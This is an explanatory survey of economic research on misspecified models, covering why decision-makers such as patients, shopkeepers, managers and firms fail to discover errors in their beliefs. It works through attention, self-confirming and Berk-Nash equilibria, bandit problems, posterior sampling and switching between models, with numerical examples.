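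| Kind of model | Example | Survives every goal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dogmatic, with a single state | A patient is certain of both recovery rates and wrong about them | Yes |
| Omits a possible outcome | A manager thinks an employee's work is never poor | Yes |
| Ignores a predictive signal | A patient thinks antibiotics work equally well on all infections | Yes |
| Uncertain, with wrong probabilities | A patient thinks 1/8 or 1/4 of untreated colds clear up quickly, when half do | No |
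| Expects an impossible outcome | A man thinks an oil has some chance of making him ten years younger | No |
| Uses an irrelevant signal | A manager thinks an employee works better in the morning | No |

### Questions the agent never asks

The dogmatic patient has only one state, so she can ignore everything, like the seller who knows that demand is low.

Suppose the employee's work is good 50% of the time, mediocre 30% and poor 20%. A manager who thinks it is never poor expects to lose nothing by counting poor jobs as mediocre. He then finds that half the jobs are good and half aren't, which is what he would expect if the employee did good work half the time and mediocre work the other half. If a single poor job could ruin the firm, he will keep taking that risk without knowing it.

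Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues note that such a model persists even if none of its states fits this neatly. After a poor job, the manager's model gives the whole history a probability of zero, so he may group that history with any other, including one that looks normal. The definitions permit this, but people seem unlikely to misremember so conveniently.

Suppose that patients on antibiotics recover quickly from 80% of bacterial infections and 40% of viral ones, and that both are equally common. A patient who thinks the kind of infection makes no difference counts quick recoveries overall and gets 60%. If 60% is one of the rates she considered possible, her record fits her model. She keeps taking antibiotics for viruses because she never sorts her record by kind of infection.

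### Questions with the wrong answers

A patient who is unsure whether untreated colds clear up quickly at a rate of 1/8 or 1/4 is closer to the truth, 1/2, than one who is certain that the rate is 0. If the certain patient makes no other mistake, she won't discover her error, whatever her goal. The unsure patient will discover hers if her goal is to forecast untreated colds well, because she has to count how many clear up quickly to learn which of her two rates is right. After 50 untreated colds, half of which cleared up quickly, her record is about 1,300 times less likely under a rate of 1/4 than under the true rate, and far less likely still under 1/8.

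Other goals would not lead her to discover her error. In the running example, if she only has to decide whether to buy the medicine and knows that treated colds clear up quickly half the time, she buys it at either rate, so she has no reason to count.

The man with the oil is unsure how likely each application is to work. Suppose the lowest chance he considers is 5%. If he has to forecast the results, he must notice whether the oil has ever worked. Even with a 5% chance of success each time, the probability of 200 failures in a row is only about 1 in 28,000.

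This suggests that a false cure for colds should outlast a false cure for baldness. Colds always go away, so someone who believes in a useless cold remedy never uses a surprising amount of it. But a bald man who believes in an elixir expects to be buying shampoo soon, so he can discover his error by noticing that he is still buying elixir, even if he notices only what to buy each day.

The manager who believes the employee does better in the morning also considers only wrong answers when he asks how much the time of day matters. Suppose he thinks the employee succeeds either 60% of the time in the morning and 40% in the afternoon, or 70% and 30%, when the true rate is 50% all day. To find out how much the time of day matters, he has to record it with each result. After 250 morning jobs and 250 afternoon jobs, with half of each successful, his record is about 27,000 times less likely under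 the 60/40 hypothesis, the closer of the two, than under the truth.

People who miss a real distinction are less likely to discover their mistake than people who draw a needless one. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues suggest that this is why research on categorical thinking nearly always concerns categories that are too coarse, since people eventually find out that overly fine ones don't help.

But this depends on how certain people are. Someone who thinks a variable doesn't matter is certain that its effect is zero, while someone who thinks it matters is usually unsure how much. An astrologer who was certain that Capricorns succeed exactly 60% of the time, and everyone else exactly 50%, would have a dogmatic model, and his needless distinction would be as hard to discover as the error in a coarse model.

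### Why a larger error can last longer

A patient who was certain that the untreated rate was 1/8 would also keep her error under every goal considered so far. The case of 0 therefore differs from the case of 1/8 and 1/4 mainly because the patient is certain in the first and in doubt in the second. The size of the error starts to matter when payoffs can depend on the past.

Suppose a doctor pays patients to report correctly how many of their untreated colds cleared up quickly during the year. A patient who is certain that each untreated cold has a 1/8 chance of clearing up quickly can't know the number in advance, so she has to count, and she finds about four times as many as she expected. A patient who is certain that the chance is 0 reports "none" without counting because she thinks she already knows the answer.

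Proposition 4 of the 2023 paper states that some wrong models can remain undiscovered whatever the agent's goal, even if the goal depends on the past. Any such model must give zero probability to some sequence of events that can happen. If the agent's model instead gives every possible sequence a positive probability, paying her to recite the whole history forces her to notice everything, so she discovers any error that the data can reveal.

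An error can be safe from discovery in this way only if the agent gives zero probability to something possible, but that condition isn't sufficient. For example, a patient might be certain that untreated colds never clear up quickly and that 80% of treated colds do, when the true rate is 50% for both. If the doctor paid her to count how many treated colds cleared up quickly, she would discover that the 80% figure was wrong.

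In an example from the paper, a worker has to submit receipts to recover her travel costs. If she thinks she always submits them as soon as she gets home, she never checks whether she has. If she knows that she sometimes forgets but underestimates how often, she may put the task on a to-do list and be shocked to find it still there a year later.

The theory is hardest to believe in these cases. People may notice single events but miss frequencies, which would explain why someone keeps believing that a quick recovery has probability 1/8, since one quick recovery is unremarkable under that belief. This does little to explain why someone keeps believing the probability is 0, because a single remembered quick recovery refutes that belief. People do overlook some very conspicuous things while looking for something else, but if striking events attract attention at all reliably, the larger error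 of believing the probability is 0 may be easier to discover.

The size of an error is also a poor predictor of how much it will distort beliefs. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives an example in which an agent learns from data unaffected by her actions. The same states fit the data best whether her model is right or slightly wrong, but an arbitrarily small error changes which of those states she comes to believe in.

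### Raising the stakes

An error can go undiscovered however large the losses it causes. Suppose that everything in the cold example is worth 1,000 times as much, so that the medicine costs 1,000 and a quick recovery is worth 5,000. The patient who is certain that the untreated rate is 0.2 now loses 1,000 on every cold, but still sees no value in counting untreated colds, because the perceived value was zero and multiplying it by 1,000 doesn't change it.

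Proposition 5 shows that there is no upper limit to such losses. For any wrong model that full attention would expose, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues construct a choice in which the error is stable and costly. The agent can bet either on her own model or on the true one, and a penalty ensures that she never wants to switch. At each date, a bet on her model pays

P(data so far | her model) / P(data so far | truth)

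and a bet on the truth pays the inverse. (If her model has several states, the numerator uses whichever fits best.)

The patient is certain that an untreated cold has a 0.2 chance of clearing up quickly, but the true chance is 0.5. By her model, a bet on 0.2 pays 1.36 on average after the first untreated cold and more after each later one, while a bet on 0.5 always pays 1 on average. She therefore bets on 0.2, and since she will never switch, she has no reason to look at the data on untreated colds. After 100 of them, half of which cleared up quickly, her bet pays about one five-billionth, and the bet on 0.5 pays about five billion.

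Nobody faces a choice like this in real life. In the 2018 version, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues caution that the result means only that one has to know the agent's situation to tell whether an error is stable, not that all errors tend to be stable.

The second part of Proposition 5 shows that an agent can discover an error even if it doesn't lower her payoff. Suppose she earns 1 for reciting the whole history correctly and loses 1 otherwise. If her model allows for everything that can happen, she has to notice everything. She can recite the history correctly whatever she believes about its causes, so an error about those causes doesn't lower her payoff, but she can still discover it from the history she has noticed.

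Higher stakes matter if they change which data the agent thinks she needs, though they can also make her stop looking. The 2018 version proves this for a choice between two options, such as a branded painkiller and a cheaper generic. Suppose both work on 60% of headaches, and the branded one costs 1 more. A buyer thinks the branded one works on 60% or 80% of headaches and the generic on 40% or 50%. She therefore thinks the brand raises the chance of relief by between 10 and 40 percentage points.

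| Value of relief to the buyer | What she does | Does she discover her error? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 2.5 | Buys the generic without counting | No, but it costs her nothing |
| Between 2.5 and 10 | Counts how often each one works | Yes |
| Above 10 | Buys the brand without counting | No, and she overpays every time |

At 2.5, even the largest gain she considers possible is worth only 1, the extra price. At 10, even the smallest gain is worth that much. So the people who care most about relief keep wasting their money, while those who care a moderate amount find out that the generic works better than they thought possible. If the buyer had been unsure which painkiller worked better, raising the stakes could only have helped. (These results use the 2018 assumption that the agent can't recover data she ignored.)

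The claim about unlimited losses also assumes that the agent gives the truth a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the patient instead gives the true untreated rate a probability of 1 in 10,000. If that rate is right, counting could save her 1 per cold, so its expected value is 0.0001 per cold. The attention it requires would almost always outweigh that, so at ordinary stakes the assumption makes little difference. But if the stakes were a million times higher, counting would be worth 100 per cold, and she would probably start.

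Roughly, such an error can survive if the agent loses less from it than the cost of attention divided by the probability she gives to being wrong in that way. If counting costs 0.01 per cold and she gives that probability as 0.0001, she could go on losing up to 100 per cold, which is a large but limited loss.

### Letting someone else decide

An agent who is unsure of the best action may still avoid the data if she can delegate the choice. Suppose the unsure bagel seller gives her sales records to a pricing program built on her own model, and each morning she can charge the price it recommends. Her model implies that she could not earn more by setting the price herself, so she follows the recommendation every day and notices nothing else. After 100 pairs of observations, a seller who relied on her own memory would have had overwhelming evidence against her model. Here, the same evidence is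 in the program's data, but nobody looks at it.

According to Part 1 of Proposition 6, any error can survive, however unsure the agent is, if she can choose an option that carries out her own best strategy for her. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues give the example of a ride-hailing firm whose pricing program assumes that demand falls smoothly as the price rises, when in fact customers react sharply to the step from $14.99 to $15.00. If the firm's staff had to study demand and set prices themselves, they might notice this reaction.

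The argument for hiring consultants still holds, even though they also take work off the seller's hands, because a consultant who sees that sales fit neither level of demand can tell her, while the program only gives her a price. A programmer could add a warning for sales that fit none of the model's states, but under the seller's model the warning would never be useful. She therefore has no reason to ask for it, or to read it if someone adds it anyway.

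Better records don't solve the problem either, because an error that can survive without an archive of all past data can also survive with one (Proposition 6, part 2). If the archive contained anything the agent thought would improve her decisions, her strategy without it wouldn't have been sufficient. This result is nearly true by definition in the 2023 version, where she can already recall anything she wants.

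An archive can even harm an agent who would otherwise have to keep count in her head, as the manager did. A patient who records every pill she takes doesn't learn from this how many she misses. She would learn it if her doctor gave her a reason to go through the diary and count the missed pills.

### Colleagues who repeat each other

Worse feedback can sometimes help an agent discover an error in its model. Suppose a newcomer at work faces a new question every day, with two equally likely answers, and asks two colleagues, Ann and Bob. Ann is right 75% of the time, and Bob repeats Ann's answer. The newcomer thinks they answer independently. She knows that Ann is right 75% of the time, but not whether Bob is equally accurate or only guessing.

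If she comes to trust Bob, she will be overconfident. When two independent advisers who are each right 75% of the time agree, the odds that they are right are 3 to 1 multiplied by 3 to 1, or 9 to 1. She will therefore be 90% sure of their shared answer, which is right only 75% of the time.

Suppose first that she learns the correct answer every evening. To judge Bob, she compares his advice with the answers and finds that he is right 75% of the time, which is one of the two possibilities in her model. She never needs to compare him with Ann, so she may not discover her error.

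Now suppose she gets no feedback for a long time, like a teacher waiting for course evaluations. She can judge Bob only by how often he agrees with Ann. Under her model, they should agree on 62.5% of days if he is good and on 50% if he is guessing, but they agree every day. After 20 days, this record is about 12,000 times less likely under whichever of her two states fits better than under the truth. She can't miss the mismatch, because she has been counting how often they agree.

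Gagnon-Bartsch et al. suggest in their main text that good feedback generally keeps this error from being discovered, but the result in their appendix is narrower. With full feedback, the error can persist only if the newcomer is certain how good at least one of the two colleagues is. If she is unsure about both, she has to keep a tally for each, and the two tallies are always equal.

Formally, this exposes her error, but extremely slowly. If Ann has been right on 75 days out of 100, and Bob were independent of her and equally good, he would have exactly the same total about 1 time in 11. That probability falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of days. A newcomer who looked only at the current totals would be unlikely to give up her model over such a coincidence.

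In the 2018 version, the second colleague sometimes has information of his own, and the error can then persist despite full feedback, even if the newcomer is unsure about both colleagues. Suppose Ann is right 60% of the time, while Bob knows the answer for certain on 30% of days and repeats Ann on the rest. The newcomer's own hunch is that answer A is right with 70% probability. Her model implies that she should give up A only when both colleagues say B, but she should actually give it up only when Ann says A and Bob says B, because Bob contradicts Ann only when he knows she is wrong.

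With full feedback, the newcomer finds that Ann is right 60% of the time and Bob 72%. Neither figure is odd, so she keeps changing her mind on the wrong days. If feedback is missing on some days, she has to judge her colleagues on those days by whether they agree. Ann and Bob agree on 88% of days, compared with the 54% expected from independent advisers with their records.

### Finding a better model

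An agent who has noticed strong evidence against her model may still keep it if nobody comes up with a better one. This is a problem for predictions that an agent will discover her error, but not for predictions that she won't. As Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues point out in the 2018 version, a model that survives comparison with the truth also survives comparison with any other alternative, since no alternative can keep predicting better than the truth.

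*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) describes a "switcher", who has an alternative model from the start and changes to it if it fits the data sufficiently better than the one in use. Many economists choose between theories in this way. In Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues' theory, by contrast, a patient considers a rival model only after deciding what to notice. If she took the rival seriously while making that decision, she would have a reason to collect the data that could decide between the models.

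Suppose a doctor tells two patients that half of all untreated colds clear up quickly. One has been counting untreated colds and can check this against her record, but the other has counted only treated colds, so her record fits the doctor's claim and her old belief equally well. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues conclude that campaigns to correct a mistake should choose information that seems relevant to the people making it. Information that would otherwise change their minds may do little if they see no reason to take it in.

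The better model an agent finds may also be false. If the true model makes her data far more likely than her own model does, so do many other false models. For example, a patient who expected 1/8 or 1/4 of untreated colds to clear up quickly, and finds that half do, may decide that this winter's colds are unusually mild and go back to buying medicine next year.

Competition between models doesn't guarantee that the correct one wins either. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2025) studies a population in which people meet in pairs to play a game, and compares the payoffs of people who hold the established model with those of people who hold a new one. It shows that under certain conditions a wrong model can sometimes displace the correct one, but only if the wrong model allows several possible beliefs, so that the people who hold it can still learn from their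 data.

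## When the agent sees only the results of what it does

In every example so far, the agent could have seen the data that would expose its error. Without the patient's acquaintance and the bagel seller's rival, the data would be action-dependent, meaning that the agent sees them only if it takes a particular action. Even if attention takes no effort, the agent has to give up the action it thinks best to get such data.

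### The cost of a trial

A shopkeeper has one free shelf. A familiar product would earn her 0.5 a day. A new product would earn an amount equal to its success rate, the share of customers who like it. She thinks this rate is 0.3 or, with probability w, 0.6, and a single day's trial would reveal it. (The numbers are illustrative.)

If she is short-sighted and cares only about today, she compares 0.5 with the 0.3 + 0.3w she expects from the new product, so she tries it only if w is at least 2/3. If she looks ahead, a trial can be worthwhile even though she expects to lose by it today. Let her discount factor be 0.9, meaning that she values a payoff tomorrow at 90% of the same payoff today. Finding out that the rate is 0.6 would bring her an extra 0.1 on every later day, which is worth 0.9 to her now. She therefore tries the product if

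0.9w ≥ 0.2 − 0.3w

The left side is what she expects to gain on later days, and the right side is what she expects to lose today. The condition holds if w is at least 1/6.

Now suppose the true rate is 0.9, which her model rules out. She would run a trial to find out whether the rate is 0.3 or 0.6, and any trial would show that it is neither. If w is 0, she never runs the trial and loses 0.4 a day permanently.

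But the same thing happens if w is 0.1. A trial would then lose her 0.17, and its expected benefit would be only 0.09. She is unsure which product is best, and if a neighbour stocked the new one she would watch his sales with interest, since watching loses her nothing. Without such a neighbour, she never finds out which is best. This is also true if the real rate is 0.6, a possibility her model includes, so the failure doesn't require a misspecified model. Any uncertainty about the best action gave the agent a reason to look when it could get data without giving anything up, but here the uncertainty has to be large enough for the expected benefit of a trial to exceed the loss.

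A more patient shopkeeper would run the trial at a lower value of w. With a discount factor of 0.99, w would need to be at least 0.02. If w is 0, the shopkeeper would not run the trial, however patient.

An agent that is certain of a wrong model can still discover the error if the action the model recommends happens to reveal it. A shopkeeper who is certain that the rate is 0.6 stocks the new product on the first day and discovers that the rate is 0.9, even though she wasn't trying to check her model. An agent that is too optimistic about an untried option therefore tends to try it and correct the error, while one that is too pessimistic may never try it and so stay wrong forever.

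*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) illustrates the contrast with two stories. An imaginary tribe performs a ritual before every dawn because its members are certain that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as they expect, and they never skip the ritual, so they never learn that it would rise anyway. A governor in colonial India is just as certain that paying a bounty for dead cobras will reduce their number. When he pays it, people breed cobras for the money, some escape, and there are more snakes than before. Both the tribe and the governor are certain of a wrong model, but only the governor's model leads to an action whose result refutes it.

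### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Economists and statisticians call choices like the shopkeeper's bandit problems, after a gambler who has to decide which slot machines to play. In most of them, a single trial gives only noisy evidence of how good an option is. A run of bad luck can then make the agent underestimate an option so much that it stops trying it, and so gets no more data that could correct the estimate. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that even a seller who experiments optimally may settle permanently on the worse of two prices.

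Andrew McLennan described another trap in 1984, in which the demand curves a seller considers possible agree at the price she charges. For example, suppose a seller thinks that the share of customers who buy at price p is either 0.9 − 0.4p or 1.1 − 0.6p, with equal odds. Her best price would be about 1.13 under the first curve and 0.92 under the second. If she is short-sighted, she charges 1, the best price for the average of the two curves, 1 − 0.5p. Half the customers buy at that price under either curve, so her sales don't show her which curve is right, and she charges 1 again the next day.

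She stays unsure of the best price forever, because her compromise between the two possible demand curves is the one price at which both predict the same sales. If the true curve is 0.7 − 0.2p, which is not in her model, half the customers still buy at price 1. She therefore sees nothing odd and goes on earning 0.50 per customer, although she could earn about 0.61 by charging 1.75.

The shopkeeper and this seller are both in a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine developed for games in 1993. For a single agent, it consists of an action and a belief that meet two conditions:

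- The action maximises the agent's expected payoff, judging by the belief.
- Every state to which the belief gives positive probability correctly predicts the odds of what the agent sees when it takes that action.

The agent's belief can be wrong about the results of any action it doesn't take. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) point out in their survey, *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, that this can happen even when the model is correctly specified, because the agent may never get data on the actions it avoids.

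An agent whose model is misspecified may have no state that predicts its data correctly. In 1966, the statistician Robert Berk showed what a Bayesian then comes to believe. Its beliefs concentrate on the states with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, which are the least bad fits available. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo used this in 2016 to define Berk-Nash equilibrium. It keeps the requirement that the agent's actions be optimal given its belief, but replaces the requirement of correct predictions with a weaker one. The belief may give positive probability only to states θ that minimise

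sum over actions a of (share of the time the agent takes a) × D(a, θ)

where D(a, θ) is the divergence between what θ predicts and what really happens when the agent takes action a. A self-confirming equilibrium is the special case in which this minimum is zero.

The two kinds of equilibrium differ in whether the agent has evidence of its error. In a self-confirming equilibrium it has none, so even comparing its model with the true one would not reveal the error. In the other kind, where the minimum is above zero, the evidence against the agent's model grows with every observation. The agent keeps that model only because nothing in the theory makes it consider another.

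Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. On average she would sell 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. She believes that average sales equal α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5, but the true values are 42 and 4. If she charges 2 for a long time, an α of 40 and a β of 3 fit her sales best of the values she considers possible. By that estimate she would sell 10 units at a price of 10 and earn 100 instead of 68, so she raises her price. At 10 she sells only 2 units, revises her estimates, and concludes that a price of 2 is better.

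She can't keep charging either price indefinitely. In the only Berk-Nash equilibrium, she charges 10 on one day in 36 and believes that α is 40 and β is 10/3, so the two prices look equally good to her. Each time she charges 10, she expects to sell about 6.7 units but sells about 2.

### How overconfidence feeds on its own results

An agent can also remain wrong in the long run even if it experiments, looks at all its data, and fits them perfectly. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies people who are certain that they are more able than they are and who have to learn something else, such as how much their effort achieves.

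In Esponda and Pouzo's simple version, a worker's output is on average (ability + effort) × θ, where θ is the return to effort. The worker doesn't know θ. Her payoff is output minus e²/2, where e is her effort, so her best effort equals θ. Suppose her ability is 1 and θ is 1.5, but she is certain that her ability is 2.

Even if she starts with the right value of θ, she doesn't keep it. She puts in an effort of 1.5 and expects an output of 5.25, but gets 3.75. Since she never doubts her ability, she attributes the shortfall to the return to effort and lowers her estimate of θ to 3.75/3.5, or about 1.07. She therefore works less, so ability accounts for a larger part of output. Her mistake about ability then distorts her estimate more, and the estimate keeps falling until it settles at 1. At that point she puts in an effort of 1, expects (2 + 1) × 1 = 3, and gets (1 + 1) × 1.5 = 3.

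Her prediction is now exactly right, so this is a self-confirming equilibrium. She was unsure of the best action and gathered data about it, but those data led her away from the truth. If someone had made her keep her effort at 1.5, her estimate would have stopped falling at 1.07. Heidhues and colleagues call such learning self-defeating. An effort of 2 would expose the error, because output would be 4.5 when she expects 4. But she thinks she already knows what an effort of 2 would produce, so she has no reason to try it.

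If the same worker is instead underconfident, and certain that her ability is only 0.5, an effort of 1.5 leads her to put θ at about 1.88, which is too high. She then works harder, which makes ability matter less, and her estimate falls to about 1.82. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* therefore describes an underconfident agent's error as self-limiting and not very harmful.

In *Experimentation with Self-Serving Attribution Biases*, Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2021) reach the opposite conclusion about which error is worse. Their agents are unsure of their own ability and can leave their surroundings for new ones. For example, a worker's success rate might be the sum of her ability (0.2 or 0.4) and the quality of her job (0.1 or 0.3), with the two job qualities equally common. She learns her success rate in a job after one period there. If she quits, she gets a new job at random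 and can't return to the old one. If her success rate is 0.5, she may be a weak worker in a good job or a strong worker in a bad one.

An overconfident worker has ability 0.2 but believes with 95% probability that it is 0.4. She has a good job, but because she succeeds only half the time, she concludes that it is probably bad and quits. Eventually she takes a job that really is bad and succeeds only 30% of the time. Only low ability can explain that rate, so she lowers her estimate of her ability, looks for a good job and stays in it when she finds one.

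An underconfident worker has an ability of 0.4 but believes with 95% probability that it is 0.2. She has a bad job and also succeeds half the time. She concludes that the job is probably good and stays in it for life, although she would succeed 70% of the time in a good job. With a discount factor of 0.9, she would quit only if she thought there was at least a 15% chance that she was a strong worker. Like the shopkeeper with a w of 0.1, she has a correct model and some doubt, but not enough to make a trial worthwhile.

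The two theories are compatible, because Heidhues and colleagues' agents stay in one environment and are certain of their ability. The overconfident worker's evidence comes from changing jobs. Even if she had been certain that her ability was 0.4, she would have quit and ended up with a success rate of 30%, which no state in her model allows. Her doubt matters afterwards, because it lets her accept the explanation.

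The theory might also explain why researchers rarely find underconfident people in field data. In the working paper *It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation* (2019), Hestermann and Le Yaouanq suggest that people who doubt their talent as chief executives choose other careers, so studies of chief executives don't include them. Their absence also makes the explanation hard to test.

### Patient agents with correct models

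Perhaps a patient agent with a correct model and no fixed opinions would learn the truth in the end. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, show that in a very ordinary setting it almost never does, at least if it is short-sighted. A firm chooses an amount of advertising x and observes sales

y = α + βx + noise

The agent doesn't know its baseline sales α or the effect β of advertising, but its model allows every value of both. An amount x of advertising costs x²/2, so the best amount is β.

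To separate β from α, the firm has to advertise at different levels. Each period, the precision of its estimate of β grows by roughly the square of the gap between the current advertising level x and the average of all past levels. But the firm changes x only when its estimate of β changes. As data accumulate, its estimates move less, so x moves less, and each new observation adds even less information about β. The total precision approaches a finite limit. For almost every true α and β, the firm's estimate of β settles on a wrong value with probability one.

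For instance, suppose the true baseline α and the true effect of advertising β are both 1. A firm that believes its baseline is 1.25 and the effect of advertising is 0.5 advertises at 0.5 and expects sales of 1.5, which is what it gets. Its profit is 1.375, but it could be 1.5. Like the overconfident worker, the firm overestimates its baseline and underestimates the effect of its advertising, but it has no dogmatic belief about either. Kaji and colleagues find that firms with identical priors can end up overconfident or underconfident depending only on the noise in their early data.

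*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), by the same economists, extends the result to firms that look ahead and experiment optimally, with any discount factor below one. Once beliefs are fairly concentrated, a small departure from the apparently best x costs an amount proportional to its square. The value of the information it yields is also proportional to its square, and for any fixed discount factor this value becomes too small to justify further experiments. Except at some exceptional parameter values, any policy with a positive chance of learning the true β is suboptimal. The firm can work this out in advance, so it is certain from the start that it will end up wrong about β. Only an infinitely patient firm can learn everything without sacrificing any of its long-run payoff.

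The theorem doesn't establish how wrong the firm's estimate will be, and even an estimate that is off by 0.001 counts as wrong. In simulations of the advertising firm over 1,000 periods, with a true β of 1 and a discount factor of 0.6, the median final estimate was 0.53 from one starting belief and 1.36 from another. Kaji and colleagues chose these starting beliefs to lie near wrong equilibria, but in both cases the true β was only one standard deviation from the firm's initial estimate.

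Because the precision stays finite, the firm also never becomes certain of β. It remains unsure of the best action forever, yet it stops getting data. Uncertainty about the best action leads to discovery only if the agent acts on it, and this firm rationally stops doing so. But the theorem assumes that the firm learns only from its own results. Kaji and colleagues note that outside data, competitors' actions or natural variation could change the conclusion, which is why the patient's acquaintance and the seller's rival mattered.

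### Agents that never settle

Some agents do keep trying different actions forever. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) examines posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, which online platforms use to choose prices or content. Each day, the agent picks a state at random according to its current probabilities and does whatever would be best in that state. So an agent that gives a state 10% probability acts on it about one day in ten, without calculating whether the trial is worthwhile.

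Suppose a seller thinks demand is in one of two states, high or low, and that in either state raising her price by 1 loses her one sale a day. Her best price is then 6 if demand is high and 4 if it is low. The table gives average daily sales under her two states and under two possible truths, neither of which is in her model. Daily sales vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.

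| | Sales at price 4 | Sales at price 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her model, high demand | 8 | 6 |
| Her model, low demand | 4 | 2 |
| Truth if customers are more price-sensitive than she thinks | 7 | 3 |
| Truth if customers are less price-sensitive than she thinks | 5.5 | 4.5 |

If customers are more price-sensitive than she thinks, she never settles on a price. At price 6 she sells about 3, which is closer to what she expects if demand is low, so she lowers the price to 4. At 4 she sells about 7, which is closer to what she expects if demand is high, so she goes back to 6. Whichever state she thinks more likely, acting on it produces evidence for the other. Dai and colleagues prove that in such cases the agent's probabilities never stop fluctuating. With these numbers she charges each price half the time and earns 23 a day on average, when she could earn 28 by always charging 4.

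If customers are less price-sensitive than she thinks, each price produces evidence for the state in which that price is best. She ends up charging one price forever, and early luck determines which. Dai and colleagues call this case self-confirming, but it is self-confirming in a weaker sense than Fudenberg and Levine's. If she settles on a price of 6, she expects to sell 6 units a day but sells 4.5. Her data favour high demand over low demand, but they don't fit high demand. After 20 days, the data are typically about six billion times less likely under high demand than under the true demand.

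In a simpler case, one state fits better at both prices, and the seller comes to believe it. With many states instead of two, Dai and colleagues expect agents mostly to settle on one state or keep switching among a few. They add that the broad classification doesn't depend on posterior sampling, so a seller who charged whatever price looked best could also switch forever.

This endless switching produces strong evidence of the error. After five days at each price, the first seller's sales are typically about 70 billion times less likely under either of her states than under the truth. In the earlier sections, an agent that noticed such data could discover its error. But Dai and colleagues' seller only ever compares high demand with low demand, and her data support the two about equally, so she doesn't notice that both fit terribly.

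In an example from Halpern and colleagues, the evidence is even easier to miss. An agent thinks that one of two actions succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both succeed 50% of the time. Whichever action she takes, she gradually comes to believe from its results that the other is better, so she switches back and forth forever. Their agents abandon a model only when they see something to which it assigns zero probability, and both of her hypotheses allow any action to succeed or fail. She therefore never abandons her model, even though after 200 trials divided equally between the actions, her record is nearly two million times less likely under either hypothesis than under the truth. Her error doesn't lower her success rate, since the two actions are equally good.

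An agent willing to question its model could treat the switching as a warning. David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer showed in 1988 that if an agent's model is correct, its beliefs converge for almost every true state, though not necessarily to the truth. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* finds that cycles can occur under a correct model, but only for a set of true states with zero probability under the agent's prior. So an agent that has changed its mind hundreds of times has good reason to suspect its model. Lasting uncertainty isn't such a warning, because the advertising firm remains uncertain forever even though its model is correct.

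None of the agents in this section so far can act on the warning. Esponda and Pouzo explicitly state the assumption that agents in the work they survey "do not entertain the possibility that their model is wrong".

### Ways of leaving a model

Cuimin Ba's *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* describes an agent who switches to a rival model once the data are more than K times as likely under that model as under her current one. She considers all the data she has, but those data depend on her actions.

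She can keep a wrong model forever, even if the rival is the truth, if her model initially gives enough probability to states that fit what she sees exactly. Call this probability m. Her model as a whole makes the data at least m times as likely as the truth does, so the likelihood ratio in favor of the truth never exceeds 1/m. If K is larger than 1/m, she never switches. This holds as long as she takes only actions for which those states are right, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

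By contrast, the sellers whose data fit neither of their states would eventually adopt any rival model that predicted their sales consistently better, because the evidence for it would exceed K, however large K is. The shopkeeper with a w of 0 would keep her model, because every theory about the new product fits the sales of the familiar one equally well. Being willing to change models helps an agent that has evidence against its model, but it doesn't lead an agent to gather that evidence.

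A small wrong model can be safer from rejection than a large correct one. Let K be 20. A wrong model with two equally likely states, one of which fits, has an m of 1/2, so the truth can be ahead by a factor of at most 2, which is less than K. A correct model with 50 equally likely states has an m of only 1/50. A rival that starts out certain of the right state could overtake it by a factor of up to 50, which is more than K, and with unlucky early data a wrong rival could overtake it too. Ba also finds that when agents choose how much effort to make, overconfidence can survive against any rival, but for a wide range of parameters underconfidence can't. This agrees with Heidhues and colleagues, and Ba's agents, like theirs, can't change jobs.

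Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, study how a population switches between models. Each generation learns from the actions and results of the one before, and models that lead to higher payoffs become more common. Now and then, a few people adopt a wider model. This can overturn a shared error in two ways. The people with the wider model may explain the data better and choose a better action, so their model spreads. Or they may earn no more than anyone else, but their unusual actions produce data from which the majority learns, still using its old model, that another action is better.

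A better explanation doesn't always lead to a better action. People who drop one false assumption but keep others may overcorrect, earn less than before, and die out, even though they understood the data better than their neighbours did. Fudenberg and Lanzani suggest that errors are more likely to last in closed groups of similar people. People with different preferences act differently even if they share a model, so together they see more of what the model gets wrong.

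They also prove that every self-confirming equilibrium resists all such newcomers. If the old beliefs already fit the data perfectly, a wider model can't fit them better and gives nobody a reason to act differently. This result assumes that the newcomers don't experiment. A patient newcomer to the shopkeeper's trade who gave a 5% probability to a success rate of 0.9 and a 95% probability to a rate of 0.3 would run the trial, and the next generation could learn from her results.

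Halpern and colleagues offer a way for a single agent to start such a trial without having the right possibility in mind. Their agent knows that her model may be missing something, but not what. For each action she has a guess, ξ, of the chance that it will lead to something her model can't explain, and a single guess, v*, of what such a discovery would be worth. Take the shopkeeper who is certain that the new product succeeds at a rate of 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.9, selling the familiar product forever is worth 5 to her. If she expects no surprises from it, she tries the new one if

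ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × (0.3 + 0.9 × 5) ≥ 5

If she values a surprise at 9, the value of a product with a success rate of 0.9, a ξ of about 5% is enough. If she values it at 6, she needs a ξ of about 17%. She then discovers the true rate, even though she is certain of the best action according to her own model.

The shopkeeper can't derive ξ and v* from her model, since they concern what the model leaves out, and the theory doesn't supply them either. They also matter only if her known options are poor. If the familiar product earned 0.7 a day, it would be worth 7 to her, and she wouldn't try the new product for a surprise she valued at 6, however likely she thought it was, even though the new product would really earn her 0.9 a day.

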